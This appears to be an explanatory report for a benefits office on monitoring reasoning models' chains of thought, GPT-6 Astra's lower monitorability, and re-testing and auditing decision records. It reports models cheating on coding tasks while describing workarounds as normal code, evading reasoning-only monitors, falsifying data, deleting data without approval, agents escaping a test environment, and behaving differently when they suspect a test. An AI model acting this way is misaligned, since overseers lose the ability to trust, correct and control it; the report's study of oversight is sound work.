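Redwood Research suspects that other effects of training matter more than this small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of old ones, so a model can inherit poor reasoning habits even after the company has fixed the original mistake. Grading only the answers can also change the chain of thought. For example, if graders reward a careful, inoffensive tone in the answers, the chain of thought may take on the same tone.

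### Models that can control what they write

OpenAI published its first broad measurement of controllability in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers took problems from established benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word, write only in lowercase, or end each sentence with a given word. They made more than 13,000 tasks this way and scored each model by the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

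The researchers could not easily test whether a model with a reason to evade a monitor could do so through the way it writes its reasoning. As a stand-in, they tested whether models could follow a harmless instruction about lowercase letters.

They tested 13 reasoning models, and all of them struggled. OpenAI gives scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for "any current frontier model", while The Decoder reports a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives OpenAI's lower range but lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models. OpenAI probably left it out of the range because newer Claude models had replaced it. By either account, most models followed the instructions far better in their final answers, where scores ranged from 37.8% to 69.3%.

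The failures show that the models had understood the task. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it wrote the word several times, commented, "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by no more than four percentage points. The researchers also used software to search for prompts that raised scores, but the gains mostly disappeared when the type of instruction changed.

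Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help overseers by reducing this control. The controllability of one small model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics problems. OpenAI called the overall result good news, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

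They soon rose. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of its shorter chains of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how each stage of a model's development affects monitorability. The study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

The March and November findings on reinforcement learning may be compatible. OLMo-3-7B practised only mathematics, and nothing in that training rewarded it for following instructions about style. Companies also reward commercial models for following users' instructions across many kinds of task, and these models may learn to follow instructions about their reasoning too. That explanation is a guess, but the contrast is a good reason not to generalise from one small model. Reinforcement learning covers many kinds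 of training, so an office can't infer its effect just from knowing that a company used it.

Controllability is also only an indirect sign of trouble. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. A model can score low on controllability and still omit a surname from every record, because it can do so without being instructed to.

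### Models that need to write less

The other measure in OpenAI's November study is no-chain-of-thought capability. A tester gives a model increasingly hard problems, makes it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and records the difficulty at which it starts to fail. Testers can express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve the hardest problems the model can solve.

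OpenAI found that this capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next

If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have a perplexity of 3.

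One plausible reason for the connection is that human writing skips steps. To predict the number after "her total income is therefore", a model has to work out the sum within a single run, because the text doesn't show the working. Models that predict such text better have probably learned to do more of this work inside their layers. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiled further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all leading developers to publish how the two measures move together in their own models, as OpenAI had done.

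A correlation does not prove that low perplexity causes the improvement, because developers often change a model's data, size and architecture at the same time. If low perplexity is the cause, the effect is hard to address, because although developers can stop grading the reasoning, they can't easily stop improving prediction, which is the purpose of pretraining and accounts for much of a model's usefulness.

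This affects the office's easier claims first. A model that once wrote out how it converted a weekly wage to a monthly one may start to give only the result. The draft may well be more accurate, but when it is wrong, the reviewer will have less text to search for the mistake.

### Architectures that compute more between tokens

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a model with recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and uses the same layers again before it writes the next token. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers that runs through them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run.

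Looping also loosens the constraint that Korbak and colleagues called necessity. Suppose an income calculation has five steps, each needing the previous result, and a model can do two steps between one token and the next. It must write down at least two intermediate results, after the second and fourth steps. If looping lets it do four steps at a time, it needs to write down only one. If it can do all five, it doesn't need to write down any, and a payslip misread in the first step would leave no trace in the text. Real computations don't divide so neatly, but the effect is in this direction.

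Latent reasoning goes further than recurrent depth, in which the model still writes a chain of thought, though possibly a shorter one. An ordinary model chooses one token at the end of each run, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that choice carries about 17 bits of information. A model with latent reasoning can instead pass its internal state, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, to the next run as input, so it can carry much more from one step to the next without writing any words.

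OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, or looping, in GPT-6 Astra set off a dispute about how much this design contributed to the decline in the model's monitorability. According to Understanding AI, looping seems to have contributed. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, responded to such concerns by saying that the depth of computation in Astra and OpenAI's other leading models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI attributed the decline to a general increase in capability and ruled out both the architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning as causes. The news site Sify reports that the researcher Sebastian Raschka also considers the link with looping much weaker than some headlines suggest.

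OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which makes the architecture harder to dismiss as a factor. The study doesn't establish how much looping contributed to Astra in particular. Pachocki's factor of two is reassuring for overseers who mainly care about very long plans, which a model would still have to work through in text. But many calculations in casework are only a few steps long, and a doubling could be enough to keep them out of the record.

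In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability. The two believe OpenAI dismissed them for pushing to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, customers learned of a change affecting their records mainly through press reports and public arguments.

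### Pressure to write less

Long reasoning costs money. If the office's model writes 5,000 tokens on each of 50,000 claims a month, it produces 250 million tokens. At an assumed price of €10 per million, the monthly bill is €2,500. Halving the length would save €1,250, which is probably less than the cost of one extra official. The supplier serves many such customers, so it gains far more from shorter reasoning and may train for it even if a public body would gladly pay for the longer text.

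A model trained to be brief may drop the steps that explain its decision. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with three training methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, so it affects only chains that exceed it. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it. A group length penalty compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards correct ones that are shorter than the others. All three used 2,223 competition mathematics problems. The table gives some of the results for NSG, a measure by Mayne and colleagues of how much explanations help to predict decisions.

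| Model | Training method | Reduction in length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Group length penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | Not reduced |
| Qwen3-4B | Group length penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |

The same method helped one model and harmed another, so length cannot fully explain the results. Across the 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated much more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). In most settings where the explanations became less useful, more than half the loss came from models that had started to give different answers to the same question.

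The monitor's ability to spot outside influences declined less. One such influence was a sentence claiming that most of a doctor's colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. Even a short text often has room to name an influence like this, which may take a single sentence, whereas explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens.

Monitoring did get worse when chains of thought were compressed very heavily. The loss depended on how much shorter the chain was than the same model's original, not on its final length. A chain that training has cut from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 could therefore be less informative than one from another model that has always written 500. An office can't judge how much information has been lost from the length of its records.

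These results are mildly encouraging for short reasoning, but they come from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers adjusted with small add-on components instead of retraining in full. The cues also either stated someone's opinion or gave the model information from which to infer a preference. A surname is a subtler influence that models often fail to mention even in full-length reasoning, and shortening the reasoning would not fix that.

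Further training may also restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The team tested it on models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents, and monitorability improved in all three cases.

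This approach still puts training pressure on the reasoning, and it rewards only part of what a claimant needs. A long discussion of weak evidence may predict a refusal perfectly without revealing that the claimant's surname led the model to give the evidence less weight. The method looks worth testing on an open-weight model, but the office would need to run its own cue tests before and after training.

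### What could replace the chain of thought

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues bring these causes together in *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's full report from May 2026, which draws on 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-governmental organisations. Their central finding is that current oversight rests on foundations that will probably erode unless someone acts. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen, and are unsure about each but more confident about the overall direction. They consider the chain of thought the most informative signal available today, and think it is under significant pressure.

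In a summary for LessWrong, Taylor goes through the alternatives to monitoring chains of thought. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating, such as an AI agent deleting its logs. This fallback is weaker for a benefits office than for a company guarding against sabotage, because a refusal letter alone doesn't show that the refusal was wrongful.

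Overseers could also examine the model's internal activity. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. Some companies have begun to use probes in live systems, but more advanced methods are not ready for critical uses. OpenAI now uses probes as a first layer, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. The developers already knew what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. An office could build probes for an open-weight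 model, but for a hosted model it would need the supplier to give it access to the internal activity.

Another approach is to train models to be more honest, for instance to confess misbehaviour when asked. Most of this work is at an early stage, but many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, it could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace today's architectures and how far models will develop concepts that people don't share. Such concepts would make both the models' text and their internal activity harder to interpret. The experts also disagreed about whether honesty training will carry over to real use, since a model might learn to behave well only when it detects a likely test. They were also divided over honeypots, which are staged temptations to misbehave, because some doubt that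 these reveal much about what a model would do in real use.

Public bodies may rely on readable reasoning for ten years or more, so the dispute over latent reasoning matters most to them. If latent reasoning becomes standard, an office that wants readable records may have to stay with older or smaller models. If it doesn't, the decline in readability could be gradual enough for regular tests to detect. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that a safety argument does not "silently expire".

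Taylor thinks overseers can usually catch a current model that does something bad on purpose, by monitoring its reasoning or because it admits what it did. Faults the model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. A tendency to doubt claimants with certain surnames may well be one of these.

### How a deployer can spoil its own records

A public body may want tidy reasoning records because applicants, journalists and tribunals could read them, and a chain of thought can contain false starts, blunt remarks and speculation about a claimant's honesty. It could ask the model for neutral language, tell it never to comment on personal characteristics, or tune an open-weight model on records that managers consider well written. Each of these steps changes the text but may not change what produces the decision.

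Instructions about what a model should leave out of its reasoning used to be a fairly weak threat to monitoring, because models could rarely follow them. The threat grows as models become more controllable and follow such instructions more reliably. If the office tells a highly controllable model to leave nationality out of its reasoning, the model may comply perfectly and still refuse more claims from one nationality. An instruction that had little effect in last year's system prompt could therefore remove evidence after a model upgrade, even if nobody in the office has edited it.

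Tuning is riskier. If staff score the records and the office rewards the model for high scores, the office repeats OpenAI's March 2025 experiment with benefit claims instead of programming tasks. Suppose that in a test before tuning, nationality changes 40 decisions and the reasoning mentions it in 24 of them. Staff dislike those remarks and mark them down. After tuning, nationality still changes 40 decisions, but the reasoning mentions it in only two. A manager who counts the remarks will report that the problem has fallen by more than 90%, although the claimants are no better off and 22 of their cases are now harder to find.

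Training on polished examples could have a similar effect even without scores. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's review suggested that such examples might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but was unsure how much this matters in practice. An office that tunes only the wording of its decision letters might also make the model's reasoning more diplomatic, through the spillover that Redwood Research describes.

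Customers' preferences can also encourage honest reasoning. A commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, another LessWrong discussion, accepts that individual users may like reasoning that sounds nice but is false. Their employers might still prefer the truth, because it helps them spot a model's mistakes. A benefits office has that interest, provided that the people who buy and configure the system don't treat embarrassing reasoning as a fault to remove.

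To produce presentable text without altering the evidence, the office can store the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it and have a second model or an official write the explanation that goes to the claimant. When a record contains an improper remark, staff should correct whatever led to it, such as a misleading line in the guidance or a field the model doesn't need to see, and then check that the decisions have changed. If the office tunes the model, it should reward correct decisions without showing the grader the chain of thought. Because of spillover, it should also repeat its cue tests after tuning and compare both how many decisions change with nationality and how many records mention it.

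## Re-testing when the supplier changes the model

The benefits office's disclosure rates, monitor detection rate and estimate of missed problems apply to one version of one model. They may no longer hold when the supplier replaces that version, even if the new one drafts better decisions. The best-documented example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 to follow GPT-5.6 Sol.

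### How much less Astra's reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the main evidence. OpenAI ran its three kinds of monitorability test on both models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, its average g-mean² was lower for Astra than for the other model at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer.

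Most of the fall occurred because Astra wrote less. At medium effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than its predecessor's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. It also scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including one with impossible programming tasks.

The gap remained even then on two tests, one covering destructive actions and the other, called Patient Opinion, using health questions. The material that OpenAI added shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the chain of thought looked independent of it. This should concern a benefits office, because a caseworker's remark could influence a refusal in the same way, and the record might omit the remark even with longer reasoning.

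When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on an impossible programming task, it tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described such a workaround as normal code organisation. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but a monitor that looks for open admissions will miss more of Astra's cheating.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI reports controllability by chain length because longer chains are harder to control. The table gives OpenAI's figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens and two AISI measurements from the same system card.

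| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI's test | Not given | 48% | Not given | 93% |
| Time horizon without a chain of thought, AISI's test | Not given | 3.6 minutes | Not given | 30.9 minutes |

In one of its examples, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. The two older models kept discussing the question. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described models' inability to follow this kind of instruction as reassuring.

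### Results that point the other way

A monitor that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than it had with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Patient Opinion and one other test, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often, which OpenAI considers a real improvement. Some of the other gains came from quirks in the grading. A monitor that saw everything, including the chain of thought, still generally scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions.

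Astra also behaved better in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That monitor also reads the chain of thought, so less revealing reasoning could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, since many of these actions are visible without the reasoning.

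Outside tests had more mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence, because the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Astra did worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulated hacking exercises. Financial Express reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearer instructions about what was off limits cut such attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

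OpenAI argues that better alignment justified releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability. That is a reasonable argument about sabotage, if the alignment results hold up. But it gives a benefits office little reassurance, because none of these tests covers whether a claimant's surname affects the decision to refuse a claim.

### What AISI tested

AISI's estimate of 30.9 minutes is more than eight times the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for mathematics problems that each model solved about half the time. Many of the office's calculations would take a person a few minutes, so a model like Astra may no longer need to write out the steps. The office can't easily check this on Astra, because OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off the model's reasoning.

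AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than the two previous models. People can generally follow the raw text, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. AISI thinks some of these would make sense to a reader with the right context.

AISI's finding about summaries may matter more to most customers. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that customers would receive were missing. A benefit claim is a much shorter task, so the office might lose far fewer. But OpenAI gives customers only summaries, so the office should count the missing ones first.

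AISI notes that it had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. The mathematics problems may also have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30.9-minute result. AISI measured abilities that could help a model avoid monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra does so. It makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### The dispute over the cause

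OpenAI links the change to greater capability partly because Astra's controllability rose along with its ability to work without a chain of thought. It is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. It says it is still investigating.

Some critics doubt that capability explains such a large jump, and point out that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning but not during that of earlier models. Some suspect the cause is the training data, which may now include many accounts of companies reading their models' reasoning. Others suspect recurrent depth, Astra's looping design. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique made Astra's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI accepts that the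 model writes out its reasoning less often, but says it did not intend this.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) lists better pretraining and models' growing skill at managing their own reasoning among the causes. He adds that training can affect reasoning indirectly, because reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. OpenAI's November study also lists model-generated data and some architectural changes among the factors.

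On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model trained on the same types of data and with the same types of training as Astra. Yet its controllability is much closer to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the type of data can't be the whole explanation, and fits OpenAI's view that capability matters. A difference in architecture could still play a part, because OpenAI hasn't said in the system card whether GPT-6 Sol and Astra have the same one.

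If greater capability is mainly responsible for the decline, later versions will probably reveal even less, whereas a training mistake might be reversible. So far the decline has continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The office can decide whether to adopt a new version without settling the dispute over the cause, because a re-test measures the effect either way.

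### Whether suppliers' figures can replace a re-test

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures of the three large suppliers, including scores for monitors that see different material, results for individual tests, and controllability by length. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. But OpenAI doesn't publish every figure for every model, and it left its smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, out of the controllability tests.

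Anthropic's reporting has been less consistent. It published disclosure rates from hint tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but said in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test of faithfulness. Newer Claude models have controllability scores, which depend on the test prompt. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released perplexity scores for their base models, according to draganover, though only OpenAI has related those scores to what the models can do without a chain of thought.

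Google's 2025 reports on its Gemini 2.5 models describe tests of whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The results don't include the share of problems a monitor would find by reading the model's reasoning, so an office using Gemini should ask Google for that figure.

A deployer can roughly compare two versions in the same system card if the supplier used the same test on both. Comparisons between companies, or even between reports from one company, are much less reliable. OpenAI and AISI both measured controllability for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of three. The Decoder reports a score of 0.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but for chains of 10,000 characters, probably about twice as long as those behind Astra's 60.9%.

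OpenAI has published its controllability tests and many of its monitorability tests. An independent body could run them on several companies' models, but it would need the raw reasoning, which the suppliers withhold. Even Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. A large fall in a published score is a good reason to expect trouble, but the suppliers' tests don't use the office's claims, instructions or monitor, so a stable score doesn't remove the need to re-test.

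### Getting notice of a change

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about Astra, but OpenAI published the overview on the day of the release. An office that switched versions that morning would have learned about the fall too late to test for it. The contract should therefore require a long notice period, perhaps three months, with both versions available throughout.

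The supplier's duty to give notice should include changes it makes to a model without renaming it. OpenAI, for example, cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. The duty should also cover changes to the default reasoning effort and the safety filters, which can affect what the office stores. For the same reason, the office needs to re-test after changing its own instructions, forms or monitor.

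Since a supplier may fail to give notice, the office should store the exact version identifier with each case and run a fixed set of old claims every week. It can compare the length of the records, the share that are empty and the number of reasoning tokens from week to week. If 10 of 500 records are empty one week and 50 the next, something has changed, and the office can ask the supplier what it was. This check won't detect subtler losses, such as a remark that no longer appears in the reasoning.

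The office should also save a dated copy of each system card. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in its first month, correcting some health scores and rerunning updated versions of several alignment tests.

### Re-testing the office's monitor

Suppose the supplier announces a new version of the model. The office prepares 100 records from each version, each with a planted problem, and has the same monitor read all 200. The office reruns the old version instead of relying on last year's result, so that it tests both versions on the same kinds of claim and scores them the same way. The monitor catches 80 of the old version's problems and 65 of the new version's, a fall of 15 percentage points.

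Some of that difference could be chance. For two separate samples, the margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problem cases. If the detection rate falls from 0.80 to 0.65, with 100 problem cases in each test, the margin is about 12 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 27 points. The monitor has probably got worse at finding problems, but the loss could be minor or serious. Using four times as many cases in each test would halve the margin.

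| Problem cases | Caught, old version | Caught, new version | Fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 100 per version | 80 | 65 | 15 points | 3 to 27 |
| All, 400 per version | 320 | 260 | 15 points | 9 to 21 |
| Payslip errors, 50 per version | 42 | 41 | 2 points | From a rise of 13 to a fall of 17 |
| Refusals caused by a remark, 50 per version | 38 | 24 | 28 points | 10 to 46 |

The last two rows split the original 100 cases by type. Nearly all of the fall comes from refusals caused by a caseworker's remark, much as Astra's fall persisted on Patient Opinion. The office should confirm this on new cases, because if results are split in enough ways, one group will look bad by chance.

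Before it sees the results, the office should decide how large a fall it will accept in the share of problems the monitor catches. If its limit is 5 percentage points, the test with 100 cases is inconclusive, because the confidence interval includes both smaller and larger falls. With 400 cases, the whole interval is above the limit, so the new version fails. Showing that a new version is acceptable takes even more cases. If the monitor caught exactly 80% of the problems in both versions, the office would need about 500 cases from each to rule out a fall of more than 5 points. Finding no significant difference with 100 cases is therefore weak evidence that the new version is acceptable.

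Checking 400 problem drafts from each version would take about 270 hours if two officials each spent ten minutes on every draft. That is nearly two months of full-time work for one person. The office can start with 100 from each version and add more only if the result is unclear, provided it sets this rule in advance and adjusts its analysis for looking at the data more than once.

Detection rates alone don't show how many problems get through. With 500 problem claims a month, the office would miss 175 instead of 100. But the new version may make fewer mistakes, and if it produced fewer than about 286 problem claims a month, the office would miss fewer than 100 despite the weaker monitor. The re-test should therefore also measure how often each version makes each kind of mistake and how many sound claims the monitor flags. It should include a new cue test to measure how often nationality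 or surname changes a decision.

### Choosing what to do

The office may be able to recover some of the loss. If the new version's records are shorter, the office can raise the reasoning effort and test again. At the price assumed earlier, doubling the reasoning from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens a claim would add €2,500 a month. The office can also revise the monitor's instructions to suit the new model's wording, then score the monitor on fresh cases. If the loss remains, the office has four choices.

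- **Keep the old version.** This is the simplest choice while the old version remains available, and it gives the office time to test more cases. With an open-weight model, the office can keep it indefinitely, but the supplier of a hosted model will eventually retire it. Delay also has a cost. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts to plant malicious instructions in the material it read, and Astra resisted 99.79%. A claimant's uploaded letter could contain such instructions, so an older model might be easier to monitor but also easier to manipulate.
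- **Add other checks.** The monitor can compare the draft with the file as well as reading the reasoning. Officials can check more unflagged claims, and software can rerun refusals without the caseworker's remarks. These reruns would help most in the example, because they don't depend on the model mentioning the remark. They would roughly double the computing cost for each refusal they covered, and more if the office repeated them to allow for chance.
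- **Narrow the use.** The office could let the new version calculate incomes, where the monitor still finds most errors and a payslip can confirm them. Officials would write the decisions that turn on whether a claimant's evidence is believable. In the example, this fits the results best if the old version is no longer available.
- **Stop.** The office should stop using the model for a type of claim if a serious problem is likely and no other check can find it. It should also stop if the supplier withdraws the old version before the office has tested the new one. To make this possible, it needs enough trained staff to decide the most urgent claims by hand, and a plan for the delay to the rest.

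## Using reasoning records in appeals, audits and inquiries

Even if the benefits office stops using a model, people will still question the decisions it helped make. Claimants will appeal refusals, auditors will review thousands of cases at once, and an inquiry may examine why the office wrongly refused a whole group of people. By then the supplier may have retired the model, and the reasoning record may be the only text left from when the model drafted the decision.

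### What a mention or an omission is worth

Suppose the claimant's surname changed the result in 1,000 of 10,000 decisions. The surname appears as a consideration in the reasoning for 25% of those 1,000 decisions and 1% of the other 9,000.

| | Reasoning mentions the surname | Reasoning doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname changed the result | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Surname did not change it | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
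| Total | 340 | 9,660 | 10,000 |

Before anyone reads the record, the probability that the surname changed the result is 10%. If the record mentions the surname, the probability rises to 250 ÷ 340, or about 74%, because mentions are 25 times as common in the affected decisions as in the others. If the record doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 750 ÷ 9,660, or about 8%, because omissions are common in both groups (75% of affected decisions and 99% of the others).

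These results depend on the assumed rates. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Probability after a mention | Probability after an omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| 5% of unaffected decisions mention the surname | 36% | 8% |
| The surname changed only 1% of decisions | 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% of affected decisions mention the surname | 91% | 1% |

The office can estimate both rates from its cue test. The pairs in which the decision changed give the disclosure rate, and the pairs in which it stayed the same show how often the model mentions the surname anyway. The second rate matters because a rise from 1% to 5% halves the probability that the surname affected the decision when the model mentions it.

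A mention of the surname may be innocent, as it is in 90 of the 340 records here. The surname on a payslip may differ from the one on the form, which is a proper reason to check whose payslip it is. The model may have quoted a caseworker's remark about the surname and rejected it. Or it may have given the surname some weight in a claim that would have failed anyway because the claimant's savings were over the limit. The benefit rules may also require the model to consider some factors, such as nationality. A reviewer should read the passage and rerun the claim with a different surname before concluding that the surname changed the result.

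### A claimant's appeal

A reasoning record helps a claimant most when it leads her to a mistake that another document can confirm. Suppose a benefits office refused her because her savings were over the limit, and the record shows that the model counted her mother's account, which the claimant helps to manage. The bank statement then proves the error. Without the record, she would have to guess where the figure came from.

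The value of the record also depends on what the appeal body is allowed to do. A tribunal that decides the claim afresh can correct the savings figure from the bank statement alone. Other courts mostly accept the facts as the official found them. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, repeats a warning that a referee who approves an error by Nevada's AI appeals tool might make it permanent, because the state's district courts can't substitute their own judgment for the referee's. In Nevada, a record that shows how the error arose could be a claimant's best evidence that the referee never made a real finding.

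If the claimant alleges that her surname counted against her, the office should not answer that the record doesn't mention it. But a passage in the record that treats her surname as a reason for doubt might well be enough to shift the burden of proof. Under UK and EU discrimination law, once a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none.

Rerunning her file repeatedly under another surname would give better evidence than anything in the record, but the office needs the same model version, instructions and documents to do this. A rerun on a newer version shows how that version would decide, which may differ from how the original version would.

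Neither the record nor a rerun can show whether an official weighed her medical letter. Only the official's own notes can do that.

### An auditor's review of many cases

An auditor who searches the 10,000 records for mentions of the surname will find 340 and, by checking them, identify 250 affected claimants but miss the other 750. The auditor can estimate the total without relying on what the model disclosed, by rerunning a random sample of 1,000 claims with the surname changed and repeating the runs to rule out chance differences. About 100 of the results (10%) will depend on the surname, with a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points, so the total is probably between 800 and 1,200.

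The auditor could also estimate the total by counting mentions:

share affected = (share of records with a mention − false mention rate) ÷ (disclosure rate − false mention rate)

In the example, this is (3.4% − 1%) ÷ (25% − 1%), which gives the correct answer, 10%. The method takes little work, but it can mislead if the disclosure rate changes. Suppose the share of records with a mention falls from 3.4% to 2.2% the next year. The surname may now affect only 5% of decisions, or it may still affect 10% while the disclosure rate has fallen to 13%. Both would produce exactly 2.2%, and only new reruns can show which is true.

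Reasoning records are more useful to an auditor for suggesting what to test. An auditor who planned to test surnames and nationality might read the records of a few hundred refusals and notice that the reasoning repeatedly mentions claimants' spelling. The auditor could then rerun those cases with the spelling corrected to see whether the decisions change.

Before relying on a search of the records, the auditor must check that they are complete. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, cites research showing that records written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the content or timing of records, or falsifying them. The auditor should therefore compare the records with something the office doesn't control. If payments and refusal letters show 50,000 decisions in a month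 and the archive holds 49,200 records, 800 are missing. If the supplier's invoices show how many reasoning tokens the office paid for, the auditor can also check the records against those.

### An inquiry after a failure

A lawsuit over cancelled research grants shows what investigators may need when a public body's use of AI goes wrong. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Two staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had led the selection. The federal court for the Southern District of New York found in May 2026 that one of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He didn't define the term, and he asked for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered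 yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

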